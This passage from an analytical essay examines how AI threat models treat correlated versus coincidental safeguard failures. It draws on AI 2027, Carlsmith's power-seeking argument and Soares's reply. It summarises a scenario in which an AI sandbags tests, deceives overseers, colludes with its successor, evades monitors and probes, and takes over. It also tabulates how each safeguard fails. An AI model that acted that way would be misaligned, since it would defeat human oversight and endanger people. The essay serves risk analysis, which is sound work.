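| AI systems learn early to fake good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Training on a narrow task causes widespread misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
| Safety training carries over badly to new situations | 6 | 0 |

The last condition is the most widely shared, and only Scientist AI avoids it. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have exactly the same weaknesses, and human feedback shares all of them except vulnerability to collusion. These three are also the cheapest to use. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI differ most from these three. Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair in the table with no weakness in common, even if every unclear answer turns out to be a yes.

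A company racing to launch would probably give up Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because Dung and Mai think those two cost the most. It would keep the three cheaper techniques, which would survive the race but share nearly all their other weaknesses. Dropping the two expensive techniques would therefore leave the company exposed to a second cause of failure unrelated to the race.

The table does not measure correlation. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and they ran no experiments. They also write that iterated amplification may be open to deception and collusion, but mark it as safe from both in their table. They leave out monitors and safety tests, so they do not cover most of the safeguards in the blackout example.

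Even a perfectly accurate table of this kind would not determine the probability of joint failure, because the same marks can fit different probabilities. Suppose the table marks two techniques as vulnerable to the same condition, and each fails 5% of the time overall. If the condition holds 5% of the time and always disables both, they fail together 5% of the time. If it holds half the time and gives each a separate 10% chance of failing, they fail together 0.5% of the time. If it always holds and gives each a separate 5% chance, they fail together 0.25% of the time, the same rate as for independent failures.

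### If most joint failures have a shared cause

These findings support the strongest objection to the claim that AI researchers neglect coincidences. Groups of programs and models fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and the gap widens as the group grows. If a catastrophe requires many good safeguards to fail, a shared cause is by far the most likely explanation, as the beta factor also suggested for reactor parts. A researcher who asks what could disable all the safeguards at once is therefore asking the right question, whatever their reasons for liking coherent stories.

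One reply is that correlation adds joint failures without removing the coincidences. For two safeguards that each fail with probability p and whose failures have a correlation of ρ, the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use becomes

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

The first term is the probability under independence, and it doesn't depend on the correlation. The table uses a correlation of 0.28, close to the average they found when reading verdicts from the models' internal activity.

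| Each safeguard fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with correlation | Independent figure as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.29% | 3% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 21% | 4.4% | 9.1% | 49% |
| 50% | 25% | 32% | 78% |

Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors in that study because the models were weak checkers. So this reply has some force when a company relies on two or three poor safeguards, but little when the safeguards are good or numerous, as the 704 joint failures of three or more programs show. The figure calculated by assuming independence is only a rough guide to how many joint failures are coincidences, because programs can fail together on a hard input partly through a shared cause and partly through luck.

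The better reply is that a shared cause need not appear in anyone's risk story. The AI agents' programs failed together because of a mistake about circles, and some of the students' programs because of a mistake about cosines. A threat model would have been very unlikely to mention either. Researchers often can't identify the shared cause even afterwards. Using features such as company and accuracy, Kim and colleagues could explain only a third to three-fifths of the variation in how often models agreed on errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

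The evidence that safeguards share causes of failure is therefore much stronger than the evidence that threat modelers know what those causes are. A researcher may be right to look for a shared cause but identify the wrong one, such as a launch race when the real danger is a gap in the models' shared training data. That would be a serious omission, but it would not mean the researcher had neglected coincident independent failures.

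Safeguard failures with a shared cause look just like coincidences until someone finds that cause. Knight and Leveson were puzzled when seemingly unrelated faults made programs fail on the same inputs, and they found the connection only by studying what each program computed for those inputs. A threat model that includes seemingly unrelated safeguards failing together would cover both cases, while one that lists only the shared causes its author can name would miss both hidden causes and coincidences.

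## Scenario exercises and AI 2027

The method an author uses to write a threat model partly determines whether it includes seemingly unrelated failures. Companies and governments used scenarios to plan for uncertain futures long before anyone applied them to AI. Planners call the standard method for building these scenarios "intuitive logics."

Scenario planners begin with a decision and list the driving forces that could affect how it turns out, such as prices, laws or new technology. They then pick the forces that matter most and are hardest to predict. Often they pick just two and imagine two extremes for each, which gives a grid of four futures. Finally, they write a story for each future that explains how events lead there from the present.

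The number of possible combinations grows quickly as variables are added. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, gives an example with three possible dates for human-level AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe, which produces nine futures, few enough to think through one at a time. The group also describes a study of EU competition law whose variables had 486 combinations, so the researchers considered each variable separately. Another study had 14 variables and more than 15 million combinations. The researchers surveyed experts, used a computer to find four clusters in the experts' forecasts, and wrote a narrative for each.

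The two forces in a grid can be unrelated, so the method can combine conditions that have nothing to do with each other. But planners choose forces that make the futures differ. In a grid about competition and safety, the launch race would fill one corner, while the full-disk accident would fit all four equally well and so would probably appear in none. Clustering experts' forecasts can also lose coincidences, because it keeps the combinations that experts think go together.

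### Why planners want stories

The decision researcher Paul Schoemaker, one of the method's best-known advocates, argued in the 1990s that scenarios counteract overconfidence. Managers tend to expect one future and consider too narrow a range around it, and a detailed story about a different future helps them take it seriously. Schoemaker recognised that this works partly through the conjunction fallacy, and saw it as using one bias to offset another. A manager who thinks a blackout is impossible may be better off after reading about the launch race, even if the story makes a launch race seem somewhat too likely. However, this only helps with risks that somebody has written about.

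Scenario planners often avoid exaggerated probabilities by not assigning any. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* defends using plausibility instead, drawing on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed asking how surprised people would be by an outcome. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to 100%, so four incompatible futures can all be entirely unsurprising. But a company with a limited budget can't decide whether to spend more on the launch race or the full disk just by knowing that both are plausible.

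### What happens when people add probabilities

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how scenarios affect people's later probability estimates. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is best known for dividing experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. Foxes forecast better and learned more from their mistakes. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes changed their beliefs after a surprising result by about 59% of the amount their own earlier odds required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

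Foxes did worse than hedgehogs in Tetlock's scenario experiments, which asked people to judge the probability of possible futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. When people broke the futures down into more detailed versions and imagined how each could come about, their probabilities rose, until those of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. Foxes were more prone to this because they are more likely to find something plausible in every story, including those a hedgehog could dismiss for conflicting with his big idea.

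An invented example shows how this could affect coincidences. A forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will cause a major blackout within ten years, with 25 percentage points from linked failures and 5 from coincidences. After writing three detailed stories about linked failures, the forecaster doubles their combined probability.

| Future | Before writing | After writing | Scaled back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
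| No blackout | 70% | 70% | 56% |
| Blackout from linked failures | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Blackout from a coincidence | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | 125% | 100% |

Scaling the figures back corrects their total but leaves the ratio between them distorted. The forecaster first rated linked failures five times as probable as a coincidence, then ten times as probable, despite learning nothing new. The forecaster would therefore be underrating coincidences relative to linked failures. The probability assigned to a coincidence hardly changed, though, and could still be too high.

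If the forecaster had also written about the full disk, the probability they gave it might have doubled as well. Tetlock's results suggest a bias towards events that people describe in detail, whether or not those events are linked. This bias favours linked events over coincidences only if planners mostly write about linked events, as the intuitive logics method prescribes.

Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a later project that trained forecasters in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development for less than an hour a year. The scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Applying that rule would expose the error in the table's third column, but not the one in the fourth.

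### Planning without causes

Derbyshire and Wright (2014), in *Preparing for the future*, criticize scenario planning for a reason close to the worry about coincidences. They argue that intuitive logics emphasizes how events cause one another so heavily that it limits how well people can prepare, and in particular that it makes early warnings look more useful than they are. Someone who sees the cuts to safety training in the launch race has reason to expect that managers may soon weaken the monitor too, but someone who finds the mislabelled entry in the full-disk accident has no reason to expect the monitor to crash.

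Their alternative is a step-by-step method that leaves out causation. They call it "antifragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's word for things that gain from disorder, and say it can replace or complement scenario planning. A power company taking this general approach might ask how bad things would get if the simulator, the monitor and the engineer all failed, without asking why they would. It might then limit how much of the grid the AI agent can switch off at once, which would reduce the damage in both accidents.

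Ignoring causes is a problem when the company tries to prevent the failures as well as limit the damage, because a planner who doesn't ask why safeguards fail can't tell whether a fifth one is worth adding. A fifth safeguard would probably have stopped the full-disk accident, since it would have had to fail for a separate reason. In the launch race, managers would probably have weakened it along with the other four.

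Derbyshire and Wright later took a less drastic position in *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method* (2016). They object that planners look too much for what Aristotle called efficient causes, the events that set other events in motion, and propose considering his other kinds of cause as well. In the blackout example, the full disk is an efficient cause. The way the company organised its work, which let a monitor stay down for a week without anyone noticing, is closer to what Aristotle called a formal cause. A planner could find that weakness without guessing which fault would come first.

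### The story in AI 2027

AI 2027, the best-known AI scenario, departs from the usual advice to write several futures of equal standing. It tells a single story that splits into two endings in late 2027. A small team that included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, published it in April 2025. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

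*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI agents to speed up its own research. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, bringing the two countries closer in the AI race. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. By September it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and secretly works against the company.

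OpenBrain's safety researchers become suspicious of Agent-4 because it gets better at some safety tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back, and because probes of its internal activity detect thoughts about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China only two months behind.

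In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of politicians and generals. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, but the two existing AIs design it to serve their own interests. The shared AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and shuts it down. It then builds models whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control.

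The AI 2027 team wrote a concrete story because they find most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They hoped that writing a full scenario would make them notice questions they had missed, and that specific predictions would let people judge later who had been right. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland adds that a scenario feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again.

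### Why the safeguards fail

The table applies the reading test to the race ending, listing the main safeguards and the reason the story gives for each failure.

| Safeguard | How it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training the AI to follow written rules | It rewards answers that only look honest | People can't check the answers; performance comes first |
| Reading the AI's reasoning | From Agent-3 on, the models no longer think in words | Performance comes first |
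| Tests that tempt the AI to misbehave | Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well | Deception; the tests are simpler than real work |
| Monitoring by other AIs | Agents 2 and 3 are too weak, and Agent-4 helps Agent-5 | The gap in ability; collusion |
| Probes of internal activity | They raise a real alarm, but leaders doubt it | The probes also give false alarms |
| Review by the UK's safety institute | It never sees the most advanced models | Its agreement covers only models released to the public, as OpenBrain reads it |
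| The oversight committee | It votes to keep using Agent-4 | Competition with China |
| Retraining after the leak | The warning signs disappear but the problem remains | Leaders are too easily satisfied; deception |
| The deal between the US and China | The shared AI serves the AIs that designed it | Deception |

Competition and deception explain most but not all of these failures. Agent-3 is already dishonest before any AI in the story begins to plot, because nobody can reliably tell its honest answers from ones that only look honest. The difficulty of checking increasingly capable AI is a third shared cause. Competition adds to this difficulty by making the company develop AI faster than its staff can follow, which in turn makes it easier for the AI to deceive them.

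The probes' false alarms and the wording of the British agreement come closest to being independent failures, but neither makes the catastrophe a coincidence. The committee hears about the probes' warnings and still votes to continue, largely because of China. The British institute might have raised the alarm, but the whistleblower does that anyway, so the institute's absence probably doesn't belong in the fault tree's minimal cut set.

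The race ending leaves out coincident independent failures. This omission is reasonable because an AI that wants to defeat its safeguards is a shared cause of failure for all of them. Lifland considers the disaster overdetermined once everyone defers to AIs with the wrong goals. If he is right, adding an independent failure such as a full disk would change the story's details but hardly affect its outcome.

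Researchers in the story also disagree about whether Agent-4's odd results are a coincidence. Each result could be one of the unexplained quirks that are normal in AI work, and the less worried researchers argue that the evidence is inconclusive. The safety team thinks the results together point to a single cause, and turns out to be right. In a real company, the strength of such evidence would depend on how often the tests give false alarms and whether those false alarms tend to occur together.

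### The events that a likely story leaves out

Lifland describes a problem with writing down the most likely event at each step. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. In any particular month the likeliest course is that nothing of the kind happens, so a writer who always follows the likeliest course will never include such an event. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one in the five years from mid-2025 to mid-2030 is

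1 − 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 84%.

The team tried to avoid making the story too normal, but Lifland thinks they probably didn't go far enough. He also points out that extraordinary events give critics something to attack, because the exact event the writer chooses will be very unlikely.

This is unusually direct evidence of how a threat model can leave out unlinked events. A writer can believe that some surprise is likely and still omit every particular surprise. Lifland was talking about extraordinary events in general, though, not about failed safeguards. An unrelated accident could also save people. When Lifland discusses what the AI might lose by waiting until 2030 to take over, he mentions freak events such as a solar flare or an asteroid.

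AI 2027 does include luck in its slowdown ending. Lifland agrees with his interviewer that humanity gets luckier than it should in several places there. The team spent some time trying to write a safer version, with a slowdown long enough that success would not depend on solving the problem in a few months, but they couldn't make the politics realistic.

In their account, disaster follows from pressures that already exist, while survival requires good luck. That may be accurate, but it may also reflect Tversky and Kahneman's point that a working plan is easier to imagine than the mishaps that could ruin it. In the race ending, the AIs have the plan, so the habit that makes writers overlook accidental catastrophes could also make them exaggerate the chance of a deliberate one.

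Chance matters most in the committee's vote. If two of the ten members had voted differently, the race ending would have become the slowdown ending. AI 2027 cites public pressure and the members' own fears as the reasons for the vote to slow down, but the public is just as angry before the vote to continue.

### Criticism of the details and the numbers

The conjunction rule makes any scenario this detailed improbable, and Lifland accepts that. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the AIs' particular goals in the story, and he thinks AI with the wrong goals would be less than 50% likely to kill everyone. He replies that any specific future is improbable, and that the team tried to choose what seemed most likely on the main points, such as timing, government involvement and whether the AI is safe. This is reasonable if readers judge the main points separately. An AI with other goals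 could still deceive its overseers, so the broader danger can be much more probable than the story.

Other critics examined the forecasts published alongside the story. Peter Johnson, and later the blogger titotal, pointed out problems in the model the team used to predict when AI would outperform human programmers. The team accepted some of these points, and in July 2025 they reported changes that made the median date a year and a half later. They also replaced a graph in the scenario because the original curve had not come from a run of the model. Lifland still rejects titotal's arguments against the value of this kind of work.

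The story was never closely tied to the model. Lifland says the team made few changes to the timing because moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and that the team used the model's forecasts mainly to explain its reasoning. A reader who took the plot to be the output of a calculation would have overestimated the support for it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the scenario's authors, have since moved their forecasts both earlier and later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, gives the dates by which each thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The team defines AGI as AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task.

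| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. By April the forecasts were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

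The largest change came in November 2026, after METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated Anthropic's rate of progress. From this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to, a speed-up that comes five months earlier than in the story. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All six authors now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

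Many people who thought AI 2027 moved too fast were too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. So it would have been a mistake to reject the timeline because it came in a gripping story. But fast progress is only the first half of AI 2027, and it doesn't show that AIs will deceive their overseers or that safeguards will fail for the reasons in the table.

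### An example or a forecast

A scenario can be an example of how something might happen or a forecast that it will. If AI 2027 is read as a forecast of how safeguards are likely to fail, leaving out unrelated faults, such as a full disk, implies that they play little part. An example can leave them out without implying anything about their probability.

Derbyshire (2025), in *Escaping the enlightenment’s damaging legacy*, recommends treating scenario planning as if-then thinking. On that reading, the race ending describes what could follow if AI progressed this quickly and the committee chose to race, and leaves open how likely either is. *AI 2027* claims more than that. It presents the scenario as a best guess and states predictive accuracy as its goal, although it also calls the scenario one of many possible futures.

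The best evidence that people confuse the two uses is how they read the date. The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely, which can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, and there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives in a year other than 2027.

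The AI Futures Project lists articles in the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* that implied the authors had been confident about 2027. Several newspapers also compared the old mode with newer medians, which made the change look larger than it was. The *Irish Examiner*'s *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* similarly compares 2027 with the early 2030s as the time when AI might code on its own. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo, ran in the *New York Times* under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

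AI 2027 contributed to the confusion by putting the year in its title, as Lifland partly concedes, and it had no note explaining the mode until November 2025. The evidence comes mostly from the authors' complaints about the press, and headline writers have their own reasons to prefer a definite date. It doesn't show what ordinary readers believed.

It also doesn't address coincidence, so a reader could understand the uncertainty about 2027 and still conclude that AI catastrophes happen only through races and deception. A researcher could test this by asking people how probable several kinds of safeguard failure are, with half of them reading AI 2027 first. If reading it raised their estimates for linked failures and left those for coincidences unchanged, the story would have had the same effect as the invented blackout forecast.

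More stories might help. The authors offered prizes for alternatives, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. The team has since written others. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the team thinks should happen, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. These variations show how much depends on competition and government decisions. A story in which the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons would have to vary something else, such as how long a broken monitor goes unnoticed.

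## Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

AI 2027 describes a catastrophe as a sequence of events. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead described one as six premises and gave each a probability. GPT-3 was among the most advanced language models at the time, but the premises have continued to shape the debate. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) has a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises.

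Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith worries that such a system would have a reason to take power from humans if it had the wrong goal, because power helps with almost any goal.

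### Six premises and their product

The table calls these systems "advanced agents". The last column multiplies the probabilities as far as that row.

| By 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
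| 4. Some agents in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%, and would have added a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. He treated both numbers as imprecise. Putting low or high values into the original argument gave results from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

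As in Cappelen and colleagues' argument about four layers of protection, each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them doesn't treat the premises as independent. Carlsmith's figures give a 13.5% chance that the first four premises are all true and a 5.4% chance that the first five are. Someone who multiplied those two figures, treating a trillion-dollar failure and humanity's loss of power as independent, would get 0.7%, about a seventh of the correct 5.4%.

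### Why the safeguards fail

Only premises 3, 4 and 5 require safeguards to fail. The table applies the reading test to them and includes Carlsmith's reasons.

| Safeguard | Premise | Why it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training the AI to have the right goals | 3 | Developers select for good behaviour and can't see the goals behind it |
| Limiting the AI's abilities | 3 | Developers have strong incentives to make AI more capable |
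| Monitoring, and rewards for cooperating | 3 | A more capable AI can find ways around them |
| Tests before release | 3 and 4 | The AI may behave well in order to pass, and real use brings new situations |
| The developers' own caution | 4 | Competition, and the fact that other people bear most of the harm |
| Learning from early accidents | 5 | Quick fixes hide the problem, and more capable AIs make fewer mistakes that people can detect |
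| Product recalls, laws and treaties | 5 | Fast progress leaves little time, and cautious developers fall behind |

Most of these entries fall under the three shared reasons behind the race ending of AI 2027: competition, deception, and the difficulty of understanding an AI more capable than its overseers. None of them is an ordinary fault like the full disk.

Carlsmith does describe one kind of failure with separate causes. As more developers become able to build advanced agents, the chance grows that at least one will be careless. One might be overconfident, another might care more about profit, and a third might work in a country with weak regulation. If 30 developers each had an independent 2% chance of releasing a dangerous agent, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. But these failures don't need to coincide, because one careless developer is enough.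 Carlsmith also notes that the developers' risks may be correlated, because they all face the same technical problem.

Carlsmith's report leaves out ordinary faults because it is about power-seeking AI. He contrasts such AI with a nuclear meltdown, in which the contamination spreads but isn't trying to spread, and says that he is examining one very specific worry among many. He therefore omits the full-disk accident on purpose, and readers can't infer from this how likely he thinks it is.

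### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praised the report but thought its estimate far too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* uses a shorter version of the argument from the report's appendix.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced agents become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 35% | 95% |
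| Unsafe ones take power from humans on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

Soares's argument requires only that making AI safe is too hard to finish between the time one team first builds a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody releases one. He doesn't assume it is harder than any problem people have solved before. He expects people to handle the period before release badly. In one of his examples, developers find an AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans stop appearing, which removes the evidence but not the problem. Carlsmith replied that company leaders who saw such a plan would react much more strongly.

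They also disagreed about whether a serious accident would make people more careful. Soares pointed to COVID-19, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban the riskiest virus research. Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear disasters, including Three Mile Island. Soares added that such an accident might never come, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be nearly able to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and said he was considering changing premise 5 to reflect it.

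General incompetence counts as a shared reason in the reading test, but it works differently from a launch race. A race puts pressure on every safeguard at once, whereas an incompetent organisation weakens its safeguards through many separate mistakes. Weak safeguards can easily all fail at once, even if they are independent. Soares's picture of the future is therefore closer to the full-disk accident than Carlsmith's, although Soares doesn't describe it as a coincidence.

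### Which side needs everything to go right

Multiplying the premises treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs several things to happen. Soares thinks survival fits that description better. For illustration, he supposes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of getting all three is 22.5%. In a later essay, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, because so many technical, organisational and global problems all need solving.

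Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three conditions. If humanity had even a 50% chance whenever at least one condition was missing, its chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 61% (0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5). Soares accepts that success on one problem would be evidence of success on the others, since all of them depend on how competent people are, and that this makes the chance of survival higher than simple multiplication gives.

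### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objected to the method itself. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to choose probabilities near 50%. Whatever the subject, this pushes the product towards 1.6% (1 in 64) with six premises and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspected that it came largely from the method.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, named this error. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage about a 50% chance, or about 2% for all six. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

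Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they multiply the probabilities of a series of stages. They forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, or don't change their minds enough when they try to. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so every extra stage lowers the final estimate. Yudkowsky used to call this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", and the wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* warns that such arguments may be especially persuasive to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy. Those readers have learned to distrust detailed stories, so they may trust a low estimate too much.

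The third mistake, avoiding extreme probabilities, can make an estimate too high as well as too low. Suppose the correct probability for each of six premises is 90%, but a cautious person says 75%. The product falls from 53% to 18%. But if the correct probability is 10% and the same person says 25%, the product rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 4,000. Avoiding extreme numbers makes a catastrophe look too unlikely only if most of its premises are likely, and Soares and Carlsmith disagree about whether they are. For an accident that requires several rare and unrelated faults, avoiding extreme numbers makes the estimate too high.

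### In defence of splitting the question

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the chance that a person frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he did make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he knew of no other likely route to revival. He admits that his first version was flawed because it had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. But he considers the method useful in general, because businesses use it to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and it works much better for them than guessing the final number.

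Businesses can measure each of those steps, but nobody can measure the steps to an AI catastrophe. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave a more relevant example, recalling that the best forecasters in a geopolitical forecasting project used the method all the time. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, however, claims that the method gives systematically low answers for questions such as AI takeover. Settling the disagreement would require many staged forecasts with known outcomes, and Kaufman ended his reply by asking for more examples.

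Carlsmith anticipated that extra premises might lower his estimate, so his appendix includes the shorter version of the argument. It has three premises instead of six, but both versions gave about 5%. This is weak evidence that the extra premises had no effect, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. Soares did a similar check on himself and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. Adding premises lowered his estimate even though he was on guard against the effect, but by far less than the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

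Carlsmith thinks some arguments do depend on many things. For example, winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack requires several unlikely events, and a calculation of its probability should include all of them. He thinks the skill lies in finding an argument's natural divisions, and that if one underlying factor makes several premises true, that factor should itself be a premise.

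### What other reviewers thought

Twelve reviewers of the report, including Soares, gave their own estimates, and the table shows the range. Soares appears only in the last row because his main estimate used the shorter version.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Highest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced agents are possible | 65% | 10% | Over 99% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 90% |
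| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% | 80% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 10% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | Under 1% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Under 0.1% | 98% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% | Over 77% |

The reviewer with the lowest figure for premise 6 may have misread it. Seven of the twelve overall estimates were below 5% and five were above. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah separately estimated 3%, then raised this to 4% after deciding that his figure for premise 4 had been too low.

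Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later worked on AI 2027, were among the reviewers. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65% and Lifland's was 30%. The probabilities Kokotajlo gave for the six premises multiply to only 44%, but he didn't have to derive his overall estimate from them, and he shared Soares's worry about the multiple-stage fallacy.

AI progress since then has made a 10% chance for the first premise look far too low. If that premise were certain and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's original estimate would rise only from 5% to about 8%. But the other probabilities would probably change too, because an earlier date leaves less time to make the systems safe. Soares said he would be much more hopeful if such AI arrived after 2070.

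### Paths outside the calculation

Carlsmith, Soares and the reviewers all estimated the probability of one path, in which an AI seeks power and humans fail to stop it. The agent in the full-disk accident isn't seeking power, so even a far more destructive accident of that kind would not satisfy premise 4. Neither the 0.00002% estimate nor the 77% estimate includes such accidents. Correcting the multiple-stage fallacy would change the estimated probability of the one path but would not add other paths to the estimate.

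Coincidences could also occur on the listed path. Premise 5 is true however humans lose control, so it would cover a power-seeking AI that escaped because a monitor happened to be down. Carlsmith's 40% estimate might therefore include some coincidences, even though his text gives no examples. But the experiments with shortened fault trees suggest that people give too little weight to unlisted causes. We can't tell from the report whether his estimate accounts for coincidences.

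Alex Lawsen, who has written about the different ways AI could cause a catastrophe, argues that breaking a failure story into a set of required claims, as Carlsmith does, can miss important dangers. Lawsen thinks analysts who weigh incentives overlook simple mistakes. If one person's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, everyone able to make that mistake has to see the danger, not just almost everyone. Some of Lawsen's scenarios don't involve an AI seeking power. In one, a terrorist uses a model whose weights have leaked onto the internet.

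Another of these scenarios comes closer to a coincidence. Companies rely on AI systems that work well in normal conditions but have a hidden tendency to behave badly in unusual ones. Then a war, a pandemic or an earthquake creates unusual conditions everywhere, while also distracting or overloading the people who would normally step in. The hidden fault and the earthquake are unrelated, so they coincide by chance, but the earthquake then acts as a shared cause that defeats several safeguards together. Lawsen's criticism is good evidence that Carlsmith's premises leave out serious dangers, but most of the dangers Lawsen adds also involve causally linked failures.

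### Later work on causal pathways

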